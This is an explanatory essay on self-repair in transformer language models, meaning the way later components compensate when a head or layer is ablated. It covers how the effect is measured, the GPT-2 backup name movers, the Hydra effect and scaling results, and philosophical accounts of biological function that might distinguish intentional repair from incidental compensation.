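# Distinguishing intentional self-repair from incidental compensation in neural networks: what evidence would count

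## Self-repair after ablation and how it is measured

Self-repair is an effect researchers see in trained neural networks, mainly language models, when they disable one part of the network, a procedure called ablation. Later parts change their contributions, and the output changes much less than the loss of the disabled part would suggest. This happens within a single pass from input to output, while the weights stay fixed, so the network learns nothing. The field that relies on ablation most is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside trained models.

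The word "repair" suggests a purpose. Rushing and Nanda (2024) write in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that when they first found the effect, "we assumed that models were intentionally self-repairing". They then traced part of it to normalisation, a routine rescaling of the model's internal signals, and came to think that self-repair "may be a byproduct of some other mechanism in the model", though they added that they had shown this for only a portion of the effect.

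Researchers ablate part of a network to judge its importance, on the assumption that the damage shows what the part was contributing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that this inference underlies the search for circuits (the small sets of parts that carry out a task), the attribution of outputs to parts, and the evaluation of unlearning (attempts to delete knowledge from a model). Self-repair undermines the inference because a part that contributes a great deal in the intact network can look dispensable when something downstream makes up for its absence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) observes that the part that compensates can look dispensable too when ablated alone, because it contributes little while the first part is intact.

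The right response to this recovery depends on its cause. If the later parts are there to stand in for the earlier ones, a description of the network that omits them leaves out part of its design, and the researcher should look for them. If the recovery comes from the ablation procedure, or from parts that have some other job, the researcher needs a better measurement, and calling those parts "backups" attributes a function to them that they don't have.

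### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. A fixed function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged.

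The models discussed here are transformers, which this kind of work usually describes using the framework from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Each position in the text has a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream is the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

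The model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on one position at a time. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, mixes the information at those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

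After the last layer, normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size, and a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the result into logits. Let r be the final state of the stream, S the size by which normalisation divides it, and w the row of the unembedding matrix for a given token. That token's logit is w·r/S plus a constant. Since r is the sum of the outputs of all the components, C₁ + C₂ + C₃ and so on, the logit for a given S is also a sum, with one term w·Cᵢ/S for each head and each MLP layer. A researcher can therefore calculate how much each one adds to the logit of the right answer.

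The same additive structure makes self-repair possible. Later components all read from the sum, so removing one term can change all of their inputs.

### Three ways to disable a component

To ablate a component, an experimenter runs the model, replaces that component's output with another value, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The choice of value is surprisingly important.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the easiest method to carry out, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, with no reason to think it is a neutral state for a component. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where self-repair was first observed, add that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant offset. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with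 its average over a reference set of texts. This removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what the ablation deletes.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on a different input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, judge it probably the most principled option, because the network does produce every inserted value on some text. The measured effect is noisy because it depends on which text the replacement came from, so the experimenter has to average the effects of many replacements. Mean ablation instead averages the values first and then measures one effect, so the two methods can give different results in a nonlinear network.

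Ablation methods can give very different estimates of how much damage removing a component does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or enters a state unlike any that occurred in training. To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that does the least damage and compared it with the usual choices in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By these figures, most of the harm measured by the usual methods comes from the inserted value. A later component that changes after an ablation may therefore be responding to that value as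 much as to the missing signal.

### Direct effect, total effect and the self-repair formula

This setup gives two measures of a component's importance, and self-repair is the difference between them. McGrath and colleagues take both from causal inference. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when every later component can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the intact run. Holding the other components fixed is easy in a neural network because the experimenter can read and set every value, but the equivalent is impossible in most sciences.

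McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers in the model they studied, ablating a layer reduced the answer's logit by less than the layer had been adding to it. One would expect the total effect to be larger than this direct contribution, because ablating a head removes what it adds to the answer and also deprives later components of an input they may need.

Rushing and Nanda turn the gap into a number. For one ablated head, on one token of text,

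self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect on that logit. Their example is a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablation brings its direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If nothing else responded, the logit would fall by 0.5. Suppose that it falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes elsewhere have put back three fifths of what the head had supplied. Other outcomes for the same head, invented here for comparison, show how the number behaves.

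| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the answer scores higher without the head |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Breakage: later components now do worse |

A head with a negative direct effect, which lowers the correct answer's logit, should show negative self-repair when the rest of the network offsets its removal. A negative value means breakage only if the head's direct effect is positive. Rushing and Nanda also subtract the average logit from all the logits before comparing them, so that a uniform shift, which doesn't change the probabilities, is not counted as self-repair.

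The formula is a subtraction and does not identify causes. Anything that keeps the logit from falling by the full amount counts as self-repair, whether it is one head, a thousand neurons or the normalisation step. The formula also does not capture some kinds of recovery. A head that works by passing information to later heads has little direct effect on the answer, so if another head took over that work, the formula would not isolate the substitution. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their study, and it applies to much of the literature.

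### The name movers of GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed the effect in a sentence-completion task. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification and tried to find every attention head in GPT-2 small that takes part in it. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

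Their explanation covers 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three heads at the end of the chain write the answer. These three, the name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend to the right name with an average weight of 0.59 and copy whatever they attend to. In a general test of name copying, each of them put the name it was given among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads.

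"Interpretability in the Wild" ablated all three name movers at once to check for overlooked copies. It used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names, so the inserted values held no clue to the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though the three heads had looked like the main source of the right name.

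Measuring direct effects again in the damaged network showed that heads that had added little to the answer before were now its main contributors. Wang and colleagues named eight of them backup name mover heads. By their own account the selection was loose. They took the heads that belonged to no other group and whose effect after the ablation passed a threshold of 2%. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like weaker name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the wrong name, and one follows the subject of the clause. The ablation also changed the negative heads, which pushed the right name down less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to push it up.

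Recovery thus had two sources from the start: heads that added more and heads that subtracted less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later explained some of it by what the subtracting heads ordinarily do. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that dropout, the random disabling of units during training, had made the model robust to missing parts, but they stated that both the reason for the compensation and its mechanism were unclear.

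Later measurements show the same basic effect but differ on its size. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference on their prompts fell from 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of those heads' separate effects. Compensation predicts a ratio above one, because each group masks part of the other's importance while it is present. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reproduced the backup effect with both mean and zero ablation of the groups, so in this circuit the effect does not depend on which of the two is used.

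A proposed circuit can match the model's performance on the task and still omit every backup head, because the backups hardly matter in the intact model. Wang and colleagues therefore also required the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same heads are ablated in both. Their own circuit passed this test for randomly chosen sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but failed when they searched for the worst-case set, for which the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of the sets that caused these failures had no obvious interpretation, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from uncatalogued compensation.

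### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, on a different kind of task, so the pattern is not limited to one task in one small model. They ablated whole layers while the model answered 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. They named the result after the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. In a footnote, they conceded that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head grows and on average the network still ends up worse off.

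Researchers first run the model unmodified and record each layer's direct effect on the logit of the token that the model ranks highest. They then rerun the same prompt, replacing one layer's output with its output on another prompt, and record the direct effects again. Subtracting the first set from the second shows which later layers changed and by how much. This kind of replacement, called resample ablation, is noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

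In the examples shown, the response of the attention layers is concentrated in very few layers. Ablating attention layer 18, for instance, made attention layer 20 add far more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLP layers, which had lowered the top token's logit in the intact run, lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated.

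To go beyond examples, the study defines a compensatory effect. For an ablation at layer m,

compensatory effect = the sum, over all later attention and MLP layers, of (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it).

McGrath and colleagues computed this for every layer and prompt, and compared it with the ablated layer's original direct effect. The comparison is not very informative at either end of the network, because early layers have almost no direct effect to replace and the last layers have few layers after them that could respond. In the intermediate layers the two quantities are closely related, and at layer 23 of 32 a linear fit explains 92% of the variance.

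That figure measures how predictable the response is, while the slope of the line measures how large it is. The slope stays below one at every layer past the thirteenth, so the compensation is smaller than the loss. At the middle layers, where the effect is strongest, the changes together offset about 70% of the reduction in the logit.

A response so nearly proportional to the loss caused by ablation looks like the work of a mechanism, but McGrath and colleagues found it hard to explain why a model would have one. No one ablates layers when a model is in ordinary use, so robustness to ablation brings no benefit there and "appears to be a waste of parameters". The GPT-2 study's explanation, dropout, could not apply because the DeepMind model was trained without it. They suggested, explicitly as a conjecture, that the robustness might help during training if gradient descent sometimes breaks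 components.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and the second removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda tested whether the effect persists on ordinary text and after less drastic ablations. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on 1 million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. They resample-ablated the model's attention heads one at a time, recorded the change in the correct token's logit, and averaged the results for each head.

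Plotting that average change against the head's direct effect reveals any repair. A head with no repair falls on a line of slope −1, since the logit drops by exactly what the head had added. Many heads lay between that line and zero. Some of these were in the model's last layer, with no later attention or MLP layer to compensate for them, which was an early sign that something other than a backup component must be causing the repair. The pattern recurred in other models, including GPT-2 medium, two smaller Pythia models and Llama-7B. Since a typical head matters for only a small share of tokens, Rushing and Nanda also looked separately at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed repair there too.

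The repair was incomplete, so removing a head usually still hurt performance. The fraction restored varied across heads and layers. Rushing and Nanda note that their data rule out simple rules, such as the hypothesis that all late heads are 70% repaired.

Self-repair is even less regular within a single head. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for several heads in Pythia-410M. Two of these heads show clear repair on average, but the amount per token ranges from almost nothing to more than the head's whole direct effect, in which case the right answer scores higher after the ablation than before it. Another head in the same model, head 14 of layer 20, has sizeable direct effects, but they have no clear relation to what happens when it is removed. McGrath and colleagues had found similar scatter when they ablated layers. Single heads turned out to be no more regular, although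 Rushing and Nanda had suspected that they would be and that whole-layer ablation was too blunt.

Some of that scatter comes from resample ablation itself rather than the network, as the variation between replacements in the Chinchilla experiments had already shown. The obvious summary statistic, self-repair divided by the head's direct effect, is also unreliable because it gives extreme values when the direct effect is close to zero, and a few of these can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda avoided this by keeping only tokens with a large direct effect and capping the percentages, but they warn that both choices affect the result. Still, the overshoots are hard to reconcile with a mechanism that restores the original output. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation", which Ahmad and colleagues have since disputed.

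They thought partial repair was tolerable for finding circuits. A few components matter enormously for a given task and most hardly matter, so an ablation that understates importance by a sizable fraction will still identify the most important ones. The errors occur with borderline components and on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as with the name movers.

### How repair varies with model size

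Good performance after an ablation does not by itself show that anything downstream has changed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports ablations of the five strongest induction heads in each of several models. These heads continue a repeated sequence by attending to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. The ablations removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this ability, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which the paper describes as extreme cases of compensation. But a large model has many heads that do similar work, and if enough of them were already active, removing five would do little damage even if the rest did not change. Rushing and Nanda, who tracked changes in direct effects, had the informal impression that induction heads are not self-repaired. This is compatible with the small losses in GPT-2, because they measured how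 other components changed rather than how much of the ability survived.

Ten heads may contribute most of a model's performance on a task in one model and very little in another, so a comparison across sizes has to use ablations with similar effects. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compares six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, using ablations that remove a similar amount of direct effect in each. The task is again indirect object identification, and the ablated heads are those that retrieve the right name. The paper measures total repair as the contribution removed minus the fall in the output, which is Rushing and Nanda's formula applied to the logit difference and to a group of heads.

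| Model (parameters) | Contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.864 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 1.021 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.783 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 0.412 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.268 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.270 |

A negative fall means that the right name's lead was slightly larger after ablation than in the intact model, as happened in the three smallest models. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, more than half of the loss reaches the output. A separate comparison by Gupta and colleagues, at a loss of 0.5 logits, showed the same contrast. Pythia-410M restored all of the loss, while about 0.38 logits of it remained in Pythia-12B. The results come from one task with templated sentences and one trained model per size, so the exact size at which repair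 drops may mean little.

The same study found repair without any deletion. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, a crude version of what engineers do to make models cheaper to run. The direct contribution of those heads fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. An engineer looking only at the output would have thought the compression mild, but would have had no grounds to expect the same in the 12-billion-parameter model.

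## What "on purpose" could mean for a part of a network

The self-repair formula doesn't show whether the parts that restore an output are there for that purpose. Philosophers of biology have argued for half a century about why a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, and their accounts suggest several meanings of "on purpose". A backup head could fit one of these meanings but not the others.

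### How a thing works and what it is for

A fawn's genes and its development before birth explain its white spots. The spots' role in hiding the fawn from predators on sun-flecked ground also explains them, in a different way. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld call explanations by parts and immediate causes mechanistic, and explanations by goals or purposes functional.

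Interpretability researchers look for mechanistic explanations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes these as identifying the parts of a system, their causal interactions, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon being explained. The evidence comes largely from interventions like ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cautions that heads and neurons often don't match any meaningful role, and that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. "What is this head for?" could therefore be a bad question even when the network as a whole has a clear division of labour.

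Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld treat functional explanations as shorthand for ordinary causal ones, even though they seem to explain a present feature by a later effect. On this view, today's fawn has spots because spots hid earlier fawns, which lived to have offspring. They describe experiments by Lombrozo and Carey in which adults accepted a functional explanation of a feature only if they also agreed that the thing probably wouldn't have had the feature if the feature hadn't had that effect. We can similarly ask whether a head in a network would have its present form if it had never restored an output.

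Someone can know everything about how a mechanism works without knowing whether it was put there for a purpose. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) imagines a visitor who sees a stone standing on a dial and takes it for part of a sundial. Local people have told the time by it for centuries, but the stone fell there when an ancient building collapsed, and the "dial" is a zodiac mosaic from the building's floor. The visitor could know the stone's shape, the sun's path and the position of every shadow, but would still need the stone's history to learn whether anyone had put it there to cast shadows.

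People are also quick to see purposes. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld review studies in which adults were more willing to accept false functional explanations, such as that water condenses in order to moisten the air, when they had to answer fast. In a study by Lombrozo and Gwynne, participants read about an invented plant whose speckles come from a particular gene and attract pollinating butterflies. Participants who explained the speckles by pollination were more inclined than others to expect similar speckles on a plant that also attracted butterflies, and less inclined to expect them on a plant with the same gene. Calling a head a "backup" may similarly lead researchers to expect backups in two models to behave alike even when their mechanisms have little in common.

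### Function as causal role

Cummins argued that a part's function explains a capacity of the larger system. He thought philosophers had wrongly assumed that it must explain why the part is there. On his definition, a part has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do G, when the part can do F in that system and the analysis adequately explains G partly by appeal to that ability. The heart has the function of pumping relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes. Craver's *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* later combined this idea with mechanistic explanation, so that a part's role is its place in the organised activity of a mechanism. Amundson and Lauder's *Function without purpose* defends Cummins's concept of function as one that some research programmes in biology depend on and that involves no purposes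 or goals.

The account suits self-repair well because it allows a part to have a function without being necessary. Cummins's example is his own left kidney, whose function is to remove waste from the blood even though the right kidney could do this alone. He adds that if only necessary parts had functions, and scientists had at first known only about the left kidney, everything they had said about its function would have been false. Likewise, an ablation that leaves the output intact doesn't prove that the ablated head had no role.

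A component's causal role depends on which capacity someone wants to explain. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small contribute little to the intact model's ability to complete a sentence with the right name, but they contribute a great deal to its ability to do so after the main name movers are removed. That second capacity may interest only researchers.

This relativity leads to the main objection, which is that functions become too easy to assign. Every part of the circulatory system makes a noise, and the heart's beat explains the rhythm of the whole, so the heart would seem to have the function of producing a throbbing sound. Cummins replies that analysis is worth doing to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and that the parts are organised in a complex way. The noise of the circulatory system is little more than the sum of its parts'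 noises, so talk of functions is strained there, though he concedes that this is a matter of degree. By this standard, there is only a modest case for assigning a function to a head that adds the right name to a sum from which other heads have dropped out.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, makes a different complaint, that Cummins requires a part to be capable of what it is for. A broken can opener is still for opening cans, although it can't open any. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* replies that the usual argument against allowing dysfunction in causal-role accounts is deeply flawed, and gives dysfunction an explanatory role in them. Millikan's other example is harder to answer if one wants an account of purpose. Clouds have the role of producing rain in the water cycle, but nobody thinks clouds are there for the sake of the rivers.

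### Function as the effect that selection favoured

The rival tradition holds that functions explain why things exist. In an influential early version from 1973, Larry Wright proposed that, roughly, Z is the function of X when X is there because it does Z. Millikan turned this "because" into a claim about history. An item has what she calls a proper function if it descends by copying from earlier items that performed that function, and exists because they performed it. Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* defends the version specific to biology, in which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it.

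Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* gives three reasons for a view of this kind. First, it separates functions from lucky accidents. Noses help people breathe and also hold up their glasses, but only helping them breathe is a function. Second, it explains why a trait exists, as when biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Third, it allows for malfunction, since a broken arm still has the history that gave it its function, even when it can't perform that function.

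The standard objection to Millikan's account imagines molecules drifting together at random to form an exact copy of a living person. The copy's heart would pump and its eyes would guide it, but on her account neither organ would have a function, because neither would have the right history. Millikan accepts this and compares the copy's heart to fool's gold, which resembles gold closely enough to mislead people who know what the word means. Her definition is meant to identify what functions are in the actual world, as chemistry identified what water is, and in the actual world nothing so intricate has ever appeared without a history of selection.

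The double has a practical counterpart in networks. Two files with identical weights would behave identically under every ablation, even if one had come about by chance and its heads therefore had no selected functions. Experiments on a finished model can thus provide evidence about what training selected for, but they can't show it directly. Millikan would add that this evidence may still be very good, because she thinks complicated feedback mechanisms and goal-directed behaviour are, in practice, reliable signs of selection.

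### Function as contribution to a goal

Gualtiero Piccinini, working with Garson and Corey Maley, defended another account, which he revises in *Teleological Functions* on The Brains Blog. It defines functions as regular contributions to the goals of organisms. The account does not depend on history, which suits neuroscience because a brain structure's selection history is usually unknown. It also covers artifacts, allows for malfunction, and defines how much of a function is enough as the amount that serves the goal in the circumstances.

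Piccinini later found a fault in it, using an example from Elselijn Kingma. A full stomach may stop digesting because its owner is running hard or has swallowed a poison that paralyses it. The stomach contributes equally little to the person's goals in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini's revision takes into account trade-offs between functions that share limited resources. Running diverts blood to the muscles, which need it more urgently, while the poison stops digestion without benefiting any other function.

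Applying this account to a language model requires choosing a goal for the model. Accurate text prediction is the obvious candidate, though it is primarily the goal of the people who trained the model. Self-repair would then count as a function only if it regularly improved prediction. Ablations don't occur in ordinary use, so the repairing part would have to offset failures that do. Under this account, restoring only 70% of a lost contribution, as the middle layers of the Chinchilla model did on average, is a defect only if restoring more would have improved prediction.

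### Spandrels

A part can be useful even if its use is not the reason it exists. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) illustrates this with St Mark's in Venice. The dome rests on arches, and any dome built this way has tapering spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. The spandrels are a by-product of the structure, but artists covered them with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had shaped the building around the pictures.

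Gould and Lewontin criticised biologists who divided an organism into separate traits and then invented an adaptive story for each one. They accepted that natural selection happens; their target, Gould says in *The Pattern of Life's History*, was the notion that it is responsible for everything in the form of organisms. The corresponding mistake in interpretability would be to list the heads that change after an ablation and assume that each one exists to make that change. Some recovery may follow from the architecture, as spandrels follow from setting a dome on arches. Normalisation, which engineers include to keep training stable, is a possible source of such recovery. Other recovery may come from parts that training shaped for a different job.

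Calling a part a spandrel describes how it originated, but the part can gain a selected function later, because such a function can depend on why the part persisted as well as why it first appeared. If builders began to choose domes on arches for the sake of the mosaics, the spandrels in the new churches would be there for the mosaics. Similarly, a head could first restore outputs by accident and then keep its form because restoring them had begun to lower the training loss.

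### Four claims about a part that repairs

Someone who says a later head repairs the output on purpose could mean one of four things, each closer to the everyday sense of purpose than the last.

The weakest meaning of "on purpose" is that the head's changed contribution causes some of what the ablation removed to be restored. This can be false even when the output recovers fully, because something else may have produced the recovery.

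A bolder claim is that the head performs error-correcting control, meaning that it detects a shortfall in the output and acts to reduce it. Much simpler mechanisms can produce the same measurements. Suppose a primary head adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head always subtracts 0.4 times whatever the primary head adds. Together they contribute 0.6. When an experimenter removes the primary head's output, the later head subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.6 although the direct effect falls by 1.0. Rushing and Nanda's formula then gives a self-repair of −0.6 − (−1.0) = 0.4. Yet the later head has followed the same rule throughout, and nothing in the network has compared the output with what it should have been. This is a standing coupling, a fixed influence that was already active in the intact network.

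A controller compares the answer's present strength, a, with a target, t. The simplest controller responds in proportion to the difference, k(t − a). This equals kt − ka, so if the target never changes, the response is a constant minus a fixed multiple of a, and the controller looks just like a standing coupling. An experimenter can tell the two apart only if the target varies with the input, or if the response stays at zero until the answer falls below its target. A claim of control without either prediction adds very little to the claim of a causal role.

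Selected function means that the head exists, or keeps its present form, because restoring the output lowered the loss during training. To claim intention is to claim that the model is an agent that aims at the correct output and makes the correction as a means to it. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld quote William James on the difference between pursuing a goal and being drawn along a path. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet and press against any obstacle, whereas Romeo climbs or goes round a wall built between him and Juliet. Flexible pursuit of a fixed end is a common sign of intention, and formal definitions of intention try to make it exact, but it isn't proof. A network with many redundant heads may also recover after an experimenter blocks one route, because the other routes were already open.

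These claims can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. Like the broken can opener, a head could have the selected function of restoring an output but fail to restore it in a given experiment. Control and selected function can also each occur without the other.

Engineers may give a bridge more cables than it needs so that it will stand if one snaps. If one does, the load shifts to the others, but no cable detects the break or adjusts itself. The equivalent in a network would be several heads that all supply the answer all the time, and that training kept because some of them sometimes failed.

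A true controller can compensate for damage without having been put there for that purpose. If a window breaks in winter, a thermostat detects the fall in temperature and turns up the heating, which offsets part of the loss, but nobody installed it to make up for broken windows. Similarly, a late head that kept the model's confidence at a suitable level would raise the answer's logit whenever it was too low, including after an ablation, even though training had shaped the head to deal with ordinary variation between sentences. Evidence of control is therefore evidence that training selected the head for some function, but that function may not be repair.

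### Whether gradient descent can give a part a function

Selected functions need a process of selection, and philosophers developed the idea for populations of organisms. Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step the training program measures the loss L, the model's prediction error on a batch of text, and changes every weight w to

w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size and the derivative ∂L/∂w gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly.

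The formula strongly supports attributing functions to parts of a network, because each weight changes according to its own effect on the loss. Cummins denied that natural selection can explain why an organism has a given part. He pointed out that single-celled freshwater animals have a contractile vacuole that expels excess water, but marine species have one too, although they have the opposite problem. An individual has a vacuole because of its inherited genetic plan, and in his view selection can remove plans from the population but cannot alter them. Whether or not this argument works in biology, it doesn't apply to training, because gradient descent alters a single network's plan in response to how that network performs. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a weight that doesn't help reduce the loss fades toward zero, and a weight that lasts does so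 because its effects keep restoring it.

Garson argues that things don't have to reproduce to have functions. It is enough that a process retains some of them over others because of what they do. His main example is the competition between synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. If both eyes are covered, the cortex keeps its usual mix of cells, so disuse alone can't explain the change. The connections from the open eye must be driving out the others, and Garson concludes that they acquire a new function, carrying visual information. A neural network's weights don't reproduce either, but training retains some and lets others fade.

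Garson's theory also contains the best argument on the other side. It requires selection to occur within a population whose members affect one another's chances. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't a function of the rocks, because one rock's survival ordinarily makes no difference to the others. Garson also denies that Hebb's rule, by which a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one often activates the other, creates new functions by itself, since it involves no competition. Gradient descent could look like an elaborate Hebb's rule, because it continuously adjusts one set of weights and no rival versions of a head compete for a place.

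The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Hebb's rule strengthens a connection whatever its consequences, whereas gradient descent adjusts each weight only according to its effect on the error. Heads also affect one another's training. Once one head supplies the right answer, less error remains, so there is less pressure on any other head to supply it. This is a kind of competition, although it is between weights rather than the heads that researchers find convenient to name.

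But this competition also gives a reason to doubt that training builds backups. If the primary head always works, a second head's ability to replace it never lowers the loss, so training doesn't select for that ability. Repair can be a selected function only if there are failures during training, whether from dropout, from inputs on which the primary head goes wrong, or from accidents of training itself, as McGrath and colleagues conjectured.

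Millikan's theory can avoid the dispute over populations because it allows for derived functions, which a thing gets from the function of whatever produced it. People build training programs to produce networks with low loss, so a part that such a program produces as a means to low loss would inherit that purpose. Garson finds this account needlessly convoluted for the brain, but it may suit artifacts better, because the devices that produce them have makers with aims. The account also depends on whether restoring outputs was ever a means to low loss. Philosophers who disagree about the word "function" may still agree on that empirical question, which researchers can investigate by changing the training conditions.

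### What "designed" means for a network trained under damage

People choose a neural network's architecture, data and objective, and gradient descent finds the solution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that engineers don't design neural networks in the usual sense: "No human wrote the blueprint". Their argument would also cover a network that engineers train with dropout or other random damage because they want it to survive damage, even though it is natural to say that they designed it to repair itself.

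Cummins notes that a sundial's pointer is there because someone believed it would cast a useful shadow. Similarly, an engineer includes random damage in training because they believe it will make the network robust, but they have no beliefs about any particular head. The network's robustness is therefore a product of design, while the form of a given head is a product of training under conditions that someone designed. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, reappraises the work of the philosopher Edmond Goblot, who held that "selection" should cover intelligent design as well as natural selection. In that broad sense, both the engineer's choice of a method and the method's effect on the head are selections, and both favour surviving damage.

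A network can be in use because it is robust even though training did not shape any of its parts for that purpose. For example, an engineer might train ten networks without damaging them, test how well each withstands ablation, and release the best one.

Even if a network was damaged during training, a particular head that compensates for damage may not have been selected to do so. Dropout rewards a network for spreading a computation over many units as much as for holding some in reserve, so it may produce redundancy without any part that responds to damage. It also usually disables scattered units, whereas an experimenter removes a whole head or layer. A part selected to cover small random losses may offset a large, specific one only as a side effect. Some of the recovery may also come from normalisation or from parts with other functions, as it would in a network trained without damage.

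### What each claim predicts

Each claim has an alternative explanation in which the same recovery is a byproduct. Partial recovery is consistent with both explanations, and so is a backup head that becomes active when the name mover heads are removed. The table lists observations that should distinguish them. A result in one row doesn't settle the others. For example, a head might prove to be a real controller even though the function it was selected for has nothing to do with repair.

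| Claim | Rival byproduct account | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role: a later part restores the output | Normalisation, or the value that the experimenter inserted, produces the recovery | If the part does the work, recovery persists with other replacement values and shrinks when the experimenter holds the part at its intact output. |
| Error-correcting control: the part registers a shortfall and reduces it | A standing coupling offsets the loss without comparing the output with a target | Control predicts a response that follows the shortfall, whatever its cause, and that changes when the correct output changes. A coupling predicts the same response per unit of signal in the intact and the damaged network. |
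| Selected function: the part has its form because restoring the output lowered training loss | Training shaped the part for another job, and repair came with it | Selected function predicts that the part weakens or never forms if training offers nothing to repair. A byproduct should form wherever the other job lowers the loss. |
| Intention: the model aims at the correction | A learned pattern produces the correction without any goal | Intention predicts that correction depends on the model's registering an error, and that the model tries other means when one fails. A learned pattern should follow its usual cues, whether or not there is an error. |

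## Ruling out effects of the ablation itself

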